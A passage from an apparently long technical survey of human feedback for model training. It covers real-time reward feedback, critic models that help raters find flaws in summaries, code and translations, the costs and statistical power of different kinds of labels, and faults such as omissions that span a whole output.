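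The imitation network spares the trainer fatigue, but it learns one fixed rule even though the trainer's standards may shift. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, re-examined the GUIDE data and found that trainers often gave very different values to similar behaviour, especially in the two maze tasks. They suggest that trainers reward exploration early on and later expect the agent to head for the target. Their plots don't show when each value was given, so careless scoring could also explain the inconsistency.

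Their remedy converts the ratings into comparisons. It takes ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, and pairs each with every other, which gives 45 comparisons. A pair counts as a tie if its ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. A reward model then learns from the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. If a trainer becomes stricter over several minutes, the two ratings in each pair still reflect roughly the same standard because they were given within five seconds of each other.

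When the trainer's feedback was good, this worked better than imitating the raw values. Combining many trainers' reward models by vote worked more reliably across trainers, and in the harder tasks it beat a detailed reward hand-written by experts, which the GUIDE researchers had regarded as an upper limit for their method. Ji and Chen collected no new feedback, so all of the gain came from interpreting the existing feedback differently.

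### Where live feedback has worked

| System | Task | Trainers | Time or amount of training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Tetris | 9 | About 15 minutes, after practice | 66 lines per game by the third game |
| TAMER | Mountain Car, in which a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill | 19 | 20 attempts per run | Ahead of the best-tuned rival for five attempts, then about level |
| Deep TAMER | Bowling | 9 | 15 minutes, after practice | Six agents outscored their own trainers |
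| COACH | Five robot behaviours | 1, a researcher | Under 2 minutes each | Learned all five |
| GUIDE | Bowling and two maze games | 50 | 10 minutes | Success rate up to 30% higher than without feedback |

Rewarding single actions in real time mainly speeds up early learning. The TAMER agents played Tetris well within three games, when the other methods had barely begun to learn, but the best of those methods cleared more than 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most TAMER trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Other methods don't always catch up with more training, though. In Bowling, the standard algorithms of the time failed even after 50 million steps or more.

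The successful tasks let a person see within a few seconds whether the agent is doing well. The trainer doesn't need to know how to program or be good at the task. In Mountain Car, the four trainers without a computing background did at least as well as the other fifteen. Skill at judging still matters. The best five Mountain Car trainers beat every rival algorithm, while the worst five did somewhat worse than the strongest rival. Ji and Chen also note that GUIDE's agents learned much better from trainers who scored higher on some cognitive tests.

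Live feedback also suits physical robots, because the agent can learn as it acts. Warnell and colleagues contrast this with the clip comparisons of 2017, in which the agent needed about 10 million simulator steps while people gave their answers. With a simulator, researchers can still use comparisons and collect more information with each one. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people compared 350 pairs of recorded clips for a simulated off-road robot and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", which they couldn't give with a single key press.

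## Can a model that finds errors help human raters?

Raters miss errors partly because they have to search for them. A critic is a model that points out likely errors in another model's output, so the rater only has to check the places it marks. If a critic highlights "does not rotate" in the Moon answer, the rater can look up one fact instead of ten.

Suppose a critic marks one sentence in a ten-sentence output, and each sentence takes two minutes to check. A rater who checks only the marked sentence finishes in two minutes instead of twenty, but misses any error the critic missed. Checking all ten sentences saves no time, though the rater may notice more errors. A critic can therefore save time or help raters catch more errors, but it is hard for it to do both.

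### Flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model on critiques written by people. Raters then listed every flaw they could find in summaries that answered a question about a passage of roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens. Half of the raters also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and edit.

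Raters with the critic reported about 50% more flaws in about the same time. They found a flaw in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% without the critic, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the raters also found more major and critical ones.

Raters could have reported more flaws only because they accepted bad suggestions. To test this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. These writers later judged the flaws that other raters reported.

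| Misleading summaries | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Raters with the critic found more real flaws, and about the same share of their reports were bad. Because they made more reports in total, they also made more bad ones, about 0.39 per summary instead of 0.23. Even with help, more than half of the raters missed the planted flaw. The writer's verdict is also only one person's opinion.

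### Bugs in code

OpenAI later built a stronger critic for code, CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. CriticGPT quotes a passage of a program and comments on what is wrong with it.

To train the critic, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code from 1 to 7 on overall quality and on whether they mentioned the planted bug, missed serious problems, invented problems or raised trivial ones. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then used PPO to train the critic to score well on that model.

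Planting bugs in the code gave the raters something definite to check. They agreed more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about its general quality. Critic models trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

For comparison, contractors from the same pool wrote their own critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. Other contractors compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. On bugs that earlier raters had found in real ChatGPT answers, they preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time. They also preferred critiques by people who had started from CriticGPT's comments to those by people without its help 60% of the time.

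| Who wrote the critique | Covered the serious problems | Invented or trivial problems |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Least often | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More often | Most |
| People with CriticGPT | About as often as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The people therefore contributed mainly by deleting bad comments. They often did so, and added comments of their own less often.

A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs and also raises more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues control this balance by generating 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest total:

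total = reward model's score + bonus × number of highlighted passages

Suppose critique A highlights two passages and scores 1.0, and critique B highlights five and scores 0.6. A bonus of 0.1 per highlighted passage puts A ahead, 1.2 to 1.1, but a bonus of 0.2 puts B ahead, 1.6 to 1.4. The researchers can adjust the bonus without retraining the critic, but they don't know which setting would produce the best training labels for a language model. They also didn't train a model on labels from assisted raters, because it would have been too expensive.

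In one experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem passed a set of tests, without running the code. Critiques from a model didn't help them significantly. The researchers suspect this is because they sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but gave the critic only one attempt at each solution. The critic was also an early version. Still, the result suggests that raters can find more bugs in ordinary code without getting better at hard judgements.

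CriticGPT also found errors outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", then had people review the answers it criticised. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second raters re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Part of this gap is probably because the reviewers saw only answers that CriticGPT had criticised.

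### Suggested error marks in translation

In translation, a model can mark likely errors before annotators start, and they then keep, change or delete the marks. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) adds this step to Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark errors by severity and then score the translation. The marks come from GEMBA, a GPT-4 prompt that tends to mark doubtful text, because annotators can delete a false mark faster than they can find a missed error.

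| English–German translations from WMT 2023 | Errors marked per segment | Average score | Time per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESA without suggestions | 0.45 | 81.8 | 58 seconds |
| GEMBA alone | 1.51 | None | None |
| ESA with suggestions | 1.63 | 76.7 | 52 seconds |

The number of errors marked per segment more than tripled from 0.45, but GEMBA supplied most of the marks. The two counts also seem to come from different kinds of raters, since professional translators did the assisted work and 0.45 matches the figure that Kocmi and colleagues reported for bilingual speakers. Translators in that study marked 1.00 errors per segment without suggestions, and the increase over that figure is about 60%.

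Some of the extra marks must be real errors, because the independent MQM campaign found 3.37 errors per segment in the same translations, which left many to find. Assisted annotators' scores for individual segments also matched the MQM scores better than unassisted ESA scores did.

The suggestions cut the time per segment by only about 10%. The larger saving comes from not showing people the segments in which GEMBA found no errors, which make up 24% of the total. Annotators had added no errors to 88% of these segments. When the researchers gave the whole group a perfect score instead of using the human scores, only one pair of the 13 translations being compared changed order. Segments without errors probably take less time than average, so the saving in hours may be smaller than 24%.

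Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, had experienced MQM annotators revise marks made by themselves, by another person or by one of two automatic systems, one of them GEMBA. The marks were on news translations from the same WMT campaign. The table shows each kind of change as a percentage of the marks the annotators started with.

| Starting marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
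|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own, Chinese–English | 11% | 8% | 81% | 30% |
| Another person's, Chinese–English | 25% | 13% | 62% | 59% |
| Automatic, Chinese–English | 29% | 23% | 48% | 174% |
| Automatic, English–German | 25% | 28% | 48% | 202% |

Experts marked about two additional errors for every one that the automatic systems had marked. This casts doubt on the assumption that a segment without automatic marks has no errors. The translators in the ESA study rarely added marks to such segments, but they may have trusted the automatic system or had a higher threshold for what counts as an error.

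Starting from automatic marks didn't lead experts to mark more errors. In Chinese–English, they ended up with about 245 marks for every 100 automatic ones, compared with about 270 for people who started from nothing. But the quality of the marks improved, which Riley and colleagues measured by agreement between separate groups of annotators. Revising human marks raised the character-level F1 between two groups from 0.31 to 0.36 in Chinese–English and from 0.32 to 0.39 in English–German. When the researchers used the revised human marks as the best available answer key, annotators who started from automatic marks agreed with it better than those who started from nothing in every comparison but one, which was a tie.

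This is better evidence of quality than higher agreement among annotators who have all seen the same suggestions. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, the correlation between two annotators' scores, calculated from their marks, rose from 0.33 to 0.67, but the researchers attribute this to the shared suggestions. The correlation between the overall scores that annotators assigned directly rose from 0.38 to 0.53.

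Raters took 12% less time to revise automatic marks than to start from scratch in Chinese–English, but only 2% less in English–German. Revising human marks doesn't save time, because it adds a second round of human work.

### Do raters simply accept suggestions?

A rater can rely on a critic too much by missing errors it didn't mark or by keeping marks that are wrong. Zouhar and colleagues tested for missed errors by repeating Kocmi and colleagues' random-word check with suggestions from a critic that left the damaged text unmarked. Annotators who saw the suggestions marked the damaged text 71% of the time, compared with 56% for annotators who didn't. But the annotators with suggestions scored the damaged version below the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for those without. The groups also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate over-reliance.

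The annotators also seemed to notice when the critic was unreliable. They accepted 84% of its suggestions in the document just before a damaged one and 73% in the document just after. The number of edits they made stayed steady throughout the task, so they didn't gradually stop checking, though some may have checked too little from the start.

Riley and colleagues tested the second kind of over-reliance by adding false marks. In one document per language pair, they labelled random one- or two-token spans as major errors, avoiding anything a person had marked. Annotators kept 13% of these unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. The medians were lower, at 9% and 14%, because a few annotators accepted far more than the rest, including one who kept 79%.

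Most of these professionals, who regularly mark MQM errors, clearly checked the marks, but less experienced raters might accept more of them. If a campaign assigns different systems to different annotators, one annotator who accepts nearly everything could make the scores misleading, so it would be worth planting false marks to find such people.

### How well do critics locate errors alone?

Automatic systems are much worse than people at finding the exact words that are wrong. According to Almaghout and colleagues, the best systems in WMT's 2025 contest reached a character-level F1 of 9% to 13%, compared with 47% for human annotators.

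Their own tests in 2026 used the language models Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. The table compares how well the models agreed with people and how well people agreed with each other.

| Measure (F1) | Between people | Between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Characters inside the marks, WMT 2023 | 0.43 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Characters inside the marks, WMT 2025 | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.18 |
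| Marks that overlap at all, WMT 2025 | 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| Minor errors, WMT 2023 | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |

The models did better on the 2023 data, which they may have seen in training. On the newer data, they got about two-thirds of the human score for finding roughly where the errors were, but well under half for marking the exact characters. At least 80% of the character positions they gave didn't match the text they quoted, so the researchers searched for the quoted words instead. Developers can automate that search, but it won't recover errors the models missed.

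Almaghout and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B without step-by-step reasoning and GPT-OSS-120B with only a little, so the results for these three may understate what they can do.

### Critiques as a reward

A critic can also supply training feedback without a person checking each critique, as models that judge reasoning steps already do. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses critiques to decide where in an output a single overall score should count most. One model writes small web applications, and another reads the code, scores it against a list of required behaviours, and identifies the code responsible for each failure, such as the part that should respond to a click.

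Jin and colleagues multiply the advantage that GRPO gives each token by a weight:

| Code | Weight if the response is worse than average | Weight if it is better than average |
|---|---|---|
| Directly linked to a failure | 3 | 1 |
| Related to the faulty code | 1.5 | 1 |
| Everything else | 1 | 1.2 |

If an application has an advantage of −0.5, the faulty code gets −1.5 and unrelated code gets −0.5. If its advantage is +0.5, the faulty code still gets +0.5, but the rest gets +0.6.

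| Training method | Applications that passed |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.85% |
| Reward only if every requirement is met | 27.00% |
| Graded reward for the whole application | 33.00% |
| Graded reward, with faulty code always penalised | 37.00% |
| Graded reward, with the weights above | 41.25% |

Adding fault location to the graded reward raised the pass rate by 8.25 points. Always penalising faulty code did worse than letting the overall result decide the direction of the update, possibly because the critic sometimes flags the wrong code and a forced penalty then does more damage. Jin and colleagues instead argue that the penalty can override the comparison between responses. The figures are averages over eight evaluation runs, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

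A critique can also be wrong when the verdict is right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested models that write a critique of two answers and then pick the better one. The critique was flawed in 20% to 30% of correct picks, and more often for some models (34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised model). In maths, where a lucky guess is much less likely, models rarely reached a right answer through faulty reasoning.

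With only two options, guessing explains many of the correct picks that come with bad critiques. Suppose a model writes a sound critique and picks correctly on 60% of pairs, and guesses on the rest. Half of the guesses will be right, so it picks correctly on 80% of pairs, and a quarter of its correct picks are guesses. Training that rewards only the pick reinforces the bad critiques that come with those guesses along with the good ones.

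The researchers counted a critique as sound if it made roughly the same main points as a human one, so they may have marked some valid but different critiques as flawed. They then gave the models extra reward for matching the human points. A small model's average accuracy over seven tests rose from 61.6% to 63.4%, based on the paper's individual test scores. The paper reports the second average as 64.8%, which doesn't match those scores.

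### Shared blind spots

If a model makes a mistake because it has learned something false, a critic built from the same model may miss it for the same reason. These errors are worse than random ones because every rater who uses the critic will tend to miss the same things. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, which could make training worse.

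Zouhar and colleagues found that GEMBA, which runs on GPT-4, and the annotators it assisted both ranked GPT-4's translations first. GPT-4 may have been the best system, but the researchers treat the result as a sign of bias and suggest using two different models to mark errors.

Using different models doesn't always help. Almaghout and colleagues used four models from four developers, but all four gave high scores to the Modern Standard Arabic translations that people had scored zero for being in the wrong variety. The researchers suggest that the models favour the variety more common in their training data, and models trained on similar data will share that preference.

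One reply is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, so a model can sometimes catch its own mistakes. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries with fewer visible flaws, yet were better at criticising their own summaries. Their critiques also helped people find flaws in the same models' summaries, as the rise from 54% to 78% shows. But the researchers trained these models only to imitate human examples, and don't know whether the result would hold if both the writer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning.

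A critic may also fail to explain an error that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues had one model choose the better of two summaries, either by estimating whether each had a flaw or by writing critiques for people to judge. The estimates led to better choices, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. The model may have used clues such as writing style, which can predict a flaw without identifying it. In code, McAleese and colleagues found that critics sometimes caught bugs that a detector missed. They trained a separate model to tell whether a program contained a planted bug. In the tenth of cases where that model was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

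Another defence is to give the critic information that doesn't come from a model, such as planted bugs, human critiques or test results. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports results for human critiques on 49 examples checked by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was sound 73% of the time without help, and 92% of the time when it could compare the critique with the main points of a human one. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 27% to 73%. The sample is small, and this defence requires people to write some critiques without the model's help.

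## What does fine-grained labelling cost, and what does it buy?

Human annotators are paid for the time they spend on each mark, critique or step label, and the same money could buy a larger number of simpler judgements. The prices are hard to compare because researchers report them for different units, such as a question, a translated segment or an agent's run.

### Six minutes per question

On QA-FEEDBACK, Wu and colleagues paid workers about $1.65 per question for either fine-grained labels or preferences. Each task took about six minutes per question, so the pay was about $16.50 an hour. This suggests that fine-grained labels cost no more than preferences, but the two tasks covered different amounts of text.

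| | Fine-grained task | Preference task |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged per question | 1 | 4 |
| Work per question | Mark the errors and the missing information, then rewrite the answer | Compare six pairs |
| Time per answer | 6 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Data for training reward models | 15,438 clause labels, 5,011 sentence labels, 6,821 pairs for completeness | 14,981 pairs, without ties |

Fine-grained feedback took four times as long per answer. Part of that time went on correcting the answers, which the completeness reward model depended on. The researchers checked which passage sentences each corrected answer drew on, and ranked other answers by how well they covered the same sentences. A project that measured completeness another way could skip the corrections and save that time.

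The preference task's six comparisons also give less information than six independent ones would, because four answers can be ranked in only 24 ways. A worker who compares them consistently gives at most as much information as 4.6 independent yes-or-no answers. In both tasks, the worker has to read the passages only once per question, so judging several answers together takes less work than judging them separately.

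### Translations, reasoning steps and computer use

Kocmi and colleagues timed their translation annotators and found that ESA took 34 seconds per segment and MQM took 49. These figures are averages of each person's median time, used to limit the effect of breaks, some of which lasted hours. Pooling everyone's times instead gave 29 and 38 seconds. The MQM experts also earned twice the hourly wage.

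A budget of 100 hours at the lower wage therefore pays for about 10,600 ESA segments. The same money pays for 50 expert hours, enough for about 3,700 MQM segments. With the pooled times, the figures are 12,400 and 4,700. All four figures are probably too high, because a median gives little weight to the slowest segments.

Kocmi and colleagues also estimate that annotating a segment with MQM can take up to about ten times as long as giving it a plain score, though they had no times for plain scoring. Their estimate implies about ten seconds per score, which is barely enough to read a sentence and its translation.

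Annotation times from one campaign may not apply to another. When Zouhar and Kocmi had ten bilingual speakers use ESA on texts with many more errors, each item took 124 to 145 seconds, depending on the annotation tool. At 124 seconds per item, annotators would finish only about 2,900 items in 100 hours.

Dataset size is the best guide to the human effort of labelling reasoning steps. Assuming each of PRM800K's 800,000 labels took 20 seconds, the whole dataset would have taken about 4,400 hours, or under four minutes per solution. That total is about 13 times the 335 hours that workers spent marking errors for QA-FEEDBACK. Automatic step labels take computing time instead, which Lee and colleagues reduced by 70% by sampling continuations only for the first step and using a model's probabilities for the rest.

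Judging an agent's run takes much longer. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts on 1,019 runs in which agents used websites, phones and desktop computers, some for as many as 100 steps. Three annotators independently read every screenshot, thought and action in a run and decided whether the agent had succeeded. They tagged failed runs with types of error and rated successful ones for efficiency and fit with the user's intent. Two senior reviewers settled disagreements together, and the team rechecked the hardest cases. The whole process took roughly 800 hours, or 47 minutes per run in the final dataset.

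The table puts these prices on one scale, assuming that everyone except the MQM experts earns the same wage.

| Feedback | What 100 hours at the lower wage buy |
|---|---|
| QA-FEEDBACK, marked errors and rewrites | 1,000 answers |
| QA-FEEDBACK, preferences | 6,000 comparisons of 4,000 answers |
| ESA | 10,600 segments |
| MQM, experts at double pay | 3,700 segments |
| Plain scores, at the estimated ten seconds | About 36,000 segments |
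| Step labels, at an assumed 20 seconds | 18,000 steps |
| Verdicts on computer-use runs, with review | 127 runs |

Model judges are far cheaper than human labellers. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge Sun and colleagues tested, would cost about $100 to judge all 1,019 runs. It agreed with the human verdict on 89.7% of them, but on only 69.7% of the 284 hardest, where a program that always answered "failed" would do equally well. Human labelling is therefore most useful on failed runs that look successful.

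Training needs far more verdicts than people can give, since judging 100,000 runs by hand at 47 minutes each would take 78,500 hours. Sun and colleagues therefore built their training data from runs on which several strong model judges agreed. But the judges tended to make the same mistakes, so agreement can't remove all errors.

### How many labels does a ranking need?

Cheap labels are only worth buying if the budget covers enough of them. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) examined the statistical power of 4,004 comparisons between pairs of translation systems at Microsoft, meaning how often the comparisons would detect a real difference. Annotators had given plain scores from 0 to 100, about 600 per system.

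For English–French, 3.8 points was the smallest gap between two systems above which at least 95% of comparisons were statistically significant, but the median gap was only 1.2 points. Only 30 of the 183 English–French comparisons showed a significant difference.

Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of scores, so halving it takes four times as many scores. Detecting a gap of 1.2 points instead of 3.8 would take about (3.8 / 1.2)² = 10 times as many, or 6,000 per system. By contrast, the typical Japanese–English gap of 3.2 points was already larger than the smallest detectable gap, 2.9 points.

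Wei and colleagues looked for ways to get the same statistical power from fewer scores. Using automatic metrics to reduce noise typically made each score only as informative as about 1.2 scores without them. Checking the results at a few planned points, and stopping once a difference was clear, took 18% fewer scores for the same power. Repeated checks require a stricter significance test because they make it more likely that a chance difference will look real.

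Professionals' plain scores were only slightly less noisy than crowdworkers', with standard deviations of 26 to 27 points compared with 29. Professionals would therefore need about 20% fewer scores for the same precision, though this comparison is rough because the two groups judged different data. Expertise probably helps more by reducing bias, such as the crowd's apparent preference for literal translations.

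Freitag and colleagues estimated that an English–German ranking needs 951 ratings per system under MQM, in which raters mark errors. They simulated rating campaigns by sampling from their full data and looked for the size at which the rankings reached a Kendall correlation of 0.9 with the full ranking. With ten systems, a correlation of 0.9 means that about two of the 45 pairs change order. At 49 seconds per rating, each system would take 13 hours of expert time. This doesn't show that MQM needs more labels than plain scoring, because Wei and colleagues used a stricter test that required reliable detection of a single small gap.

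### A second opinion or a second text?

When the budget is fixed, every second rating of a text means one text fewer. If raters make independent errors, the uncertainty of a system's average score is:

variance of the average = (k × V_text + V_rater) / N

Here N is the total number of ratings and k is the number per text. V_text measures how much quality varies between texts, and V_rater measures how much ratings of the same text vary. Suppose both are 100 and the budget covers 1,000 ratings. With one rating per text, the variance is 0.2. With two, it is 0.3, because the ratings cover half as many texts. In this formula, one rating per text always gives the lowest variance.

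Real raters don't make independent errors, since a strict one is strict throughout. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, therefore tested the question on nearly 140,000 MQM ratings. Three professional translators had rated every translation, and the researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings. They then measured how often a repeated study confirmed the first:

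stable ranking probability = share of study pairs in which the second study has the same winner for every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first

A single reversed pair counts as a complete failure. In both English–German and English–Chinese, rating n documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice each.

Having the same person rate every system's translation of a document roughly doubled the stability for English–German, compared with assigning translations freely, at no extra cost. Subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by the rater's standard deviation also helped, mostly in studies where the work had been assigned badly.

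Riley and colleagues caution that their raters were experts and that a stable ranking can still be wrong. One rating per text is also too few to score a single text reliably. They cite Yvette Graham and colleagues, who had concluded earlier that this takes at least 15 crowd ratings per segment.

### Simple or detailed labels at the same price

If two kinds of label measure the same thing, the better value is the one whose variance times price is lower. An MQM segment costs 2.9 times as much as an ESA segment, so MQM is worth it only if its scores have less than 1/2.9 of the variance, relative to the gaps between systems. In the test by Kocmi and colleagues, the two methods ranked systems equally well from the same number of segments. For the same money, ESA's random error should therefore be about 1.7 times smaller, though they didn't test the methods on equal budgets.

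The same rule isn't enough to determine whether ESA is better than plain scoring. If a plain score takes ten seconds, plain scoring is better as long as its variance is less than 3.4 times ESA's, but the ten seconds is a guess. Plain scores may also have more bias, which a larger budget would not remove.

For training, QA-FEEDBACK is close to a fixed-budget experiment, because labelling each question took six minutes under either method. Fine-grained training reduced the marked kinds of error more than preference training did, though its lead in overall quality could be chance. For the same labelling time, marking errors therefore seems to have given a more useful signal about particular faults than comparing outputs. The fine-grained method took more engineering, however, since it had three reward models and several weights to tune.

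Detailed labels aren't always better. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers ranked documents better and faster by comparing them whole than by scoring them against a rubric. Detailed labels are most likely to be worth the effort when the fault is local and the developer wants to remove that kind of fault, as in QA-FEEDBACK.

### Rating only some of the material

Annotators can also save time by judging part of each output. Freitag and colleagues based their estimate of 951 ratings on three consecutive sentences per document, which spreads the ratings over more documents but keeps some context. Krishna and colleagues found in simulations on long summaries that scores from half of the clauses closely matched scores from all of them.

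Checking only half the clauses gives a rough score for one summary but a good average over many. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses, 16 of them supported by the source, and an annotator checks 10 at random. The standard error of the score is about 9 percentage points. For the average score of 40 such summaries, it is about 1.5 points. Checking half the clauses saves less than half the time, because the annotator still has to read the source document.

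Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, asked which segments to choose. They wanted to predict the average MQM score that one rater would give a whole test set from ratings of 5% to 50% of it. Drawing from every document in proportion to its length helped, because segments of the same document tend to be similar in quality. They also corrected the average with automatic metrics:

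corrected average = average rating in the sample − covariance × average metric score in the sample

The metric score is standardised to average zero over the whole test set, and the covariance measures how ratings vary with it. Suppose the sampled segments are harder than average, with a mean metric score of −0.2, and the covariance is −1.5 because segments with better metric scores tend to have fewer error points. The correction is −1.5 × −0.2 = 0.3, so the estimate drops by 0.3 points to allow for the harder sample.

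| Method | Average error, English–German | Average error, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Random segments | 0.171 | 0.290 |
| Proportional draw from every document | 0.158 | 0.250 |
| Proportional draw and metric correction | 0.147 | 0.224 |
| More segments from documents where metric scores vary most | 0.213 | 0.356 |

Focusing on the documents that looked most variable did worse than choosing at random, because the metrics predicted human scores poorly. Updating the choice after each new rating also did worse than random. Even the best method could do worse than random selection in a single draw, so Saldías and colleagues recommend it for getting a better estimate from a fixed budget, but warn that it can't reliably reduce the number of ratings needed.

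When the labels are for training, the aim is to find informative examples rather than typical ones. Lightman and colleagues, for example, chose to label convincing wrong solutions.

### Costs outside the hourly rate

Time per label excludes the time spent finding and training annotators. The qualification test for QA-FEEDBACK had five questions. At six minutes a question, the 70 or so attempts would have taken about 35 hours, a tenth of the time spent on the fine-grained labels. MQM also needs an error list, guidelines and training examples before annotation starts. Annotators speed up with practice, by about 0.17 seconds per segment for ESA and 0.20 for MQM, so in a short campaign they do a larger share of the work at their slower early pace.

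Expert review and preparing the material can each be a large part of the cost too. Before Sun and colleagues collected any runs, annotators wrote about 1,500 tasks and checked one another's, and only about 800 remained.

Setting up the software is a smaller burden. Five researchers took 11 minutes on average to set up a working example in Zouhar and Kocmi's own annotation tool, compared with 19 to 25 minutes in four other tools, and some gave up on the other tools. Zouhar and Kocmi say researchers rarely use human evaluation because of such obstacles and the price of annotators. Of 82 papers on translation models from 2025, 55 reported no human evaluation.

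Detailed rewards also need more computing. With three reward models instead of one, the 80,000 answers in the QA-FEEDBACK experiment needed 240,000 reward scores. Training the reward models took about 7 GPU-hours, compared with 4 for the preference model, and the reinforcement learning took about 30. This is little compared with 335 hours of human work, but it grows with the size of the models. Tuning the reward weights adds more, since each combination a developer tries needs another training run.

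## What do judgements of parts miss about the whole?

Suppose a user asks whether a new drug prevents heart attacks, and a language model gives this invented answer: "In a trial of 10,000 people, half took the drug and half took a dummy pill. Over five years, 50 people on the drug had a heart attack, compared with 100 on the dummy pill. People take the drug once a day."

Every sentence in the answer is true and relevant, but it leaves out that 90 people on the drug died of bleeding, compared with 10 on the dummy pill. The drug prevented 50 heart attacks and caused 80 deaths, yet an annotator who looks for false or irrelevant text finds nothing to mark.

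Adding up rewards for each sentence doesn't help much. Without its whole-answer completeness reward, Wu and colleagues' scheme would give a sentence about the fatal bleeding the same reward as a sentence saying that people take the drug with food.

Professional fact-checkers judge a statement as a whole. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) lists the labels of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. A "True" statement must leave out nothing significant, and "Half True" covers statements that leave out important details. The drug answer couldn't count as "True", although each of its sentences could.

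### Which faults can annotators locate?

Several faults, including omissions, belong to the whole output. Annotators can locate some of these with extra effort, but others have no location.

| Fault | Example | Can annotators locate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The drug answer leaves out the fatal bleeding | Not in the text, but they can write down the missing fact |
| Contradiction | A city has 2 million people on page 2 and 3 million on page 30 | Yes, as a linked pair of spans |
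| Repetition | Pages 5 and 19 make the same point in different words | Yes, as a linked pair of spans |
| Order | A history describes a strike before the pay cut that caused it | Awkwardly, by listing the events in the wrong order |
| Proportion | A book summary spends half its length on the last chapter | Only roughly, because no particular sentence is the surplus one |
| Tone | A letter of condolence is cheerful throughout | Only if a few phrases cause it |
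| Result of a plan | Five purchases of €250 each respect a limit of €300 per purchase but exceed the total budget of €1,000 | No, because dropping any one of them would solve the problem |

### Omissions that leave a gap, and omissions that don't

For *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 summarised 100 recent books in two ways, by updating a running summary and by merging summaries of separate chunks. Four experienced proofreaders read the summaries, highlighted every confusing passage and wrote a question about each one. The researchers sorted the 1,193 marks into eight types. Two of these, missing reasons and unimportant details, were not in an earlier scheme, *SNaC* (2022).

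| Errors per 100 sentences | Running summary | Merged summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained person or thing | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Unexplained event | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Missing reason | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Sudden jump in time or viewpoint | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Repetition | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Unimportant detail | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Contradiction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The first three rows are all omissions, which make up 65% of the errors in the running summaries and 57% in the merged ones. Annotators could locate them because each left a noticeable gap in the summary. For example, one summary mentioned "a mysterious man" and never identified him, so the annotator marked the mention. But the annotators hadn't read the books, so they couldn't notice when a summary never mentioned an important event.

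In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiring 14 people who had already read at least one of 26 recent works of fiction. For each book, a reader judged summaries by five models, first claim by claim and then in a general comment.

| Model | Claims rated faithful | Summaries whose reader noted omissions | Summaries whose reader noted errors of chronology |
|---|---|---|---|
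| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 52.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 80.8% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 84.6% | 50.0% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 65.4% | 61.5% |

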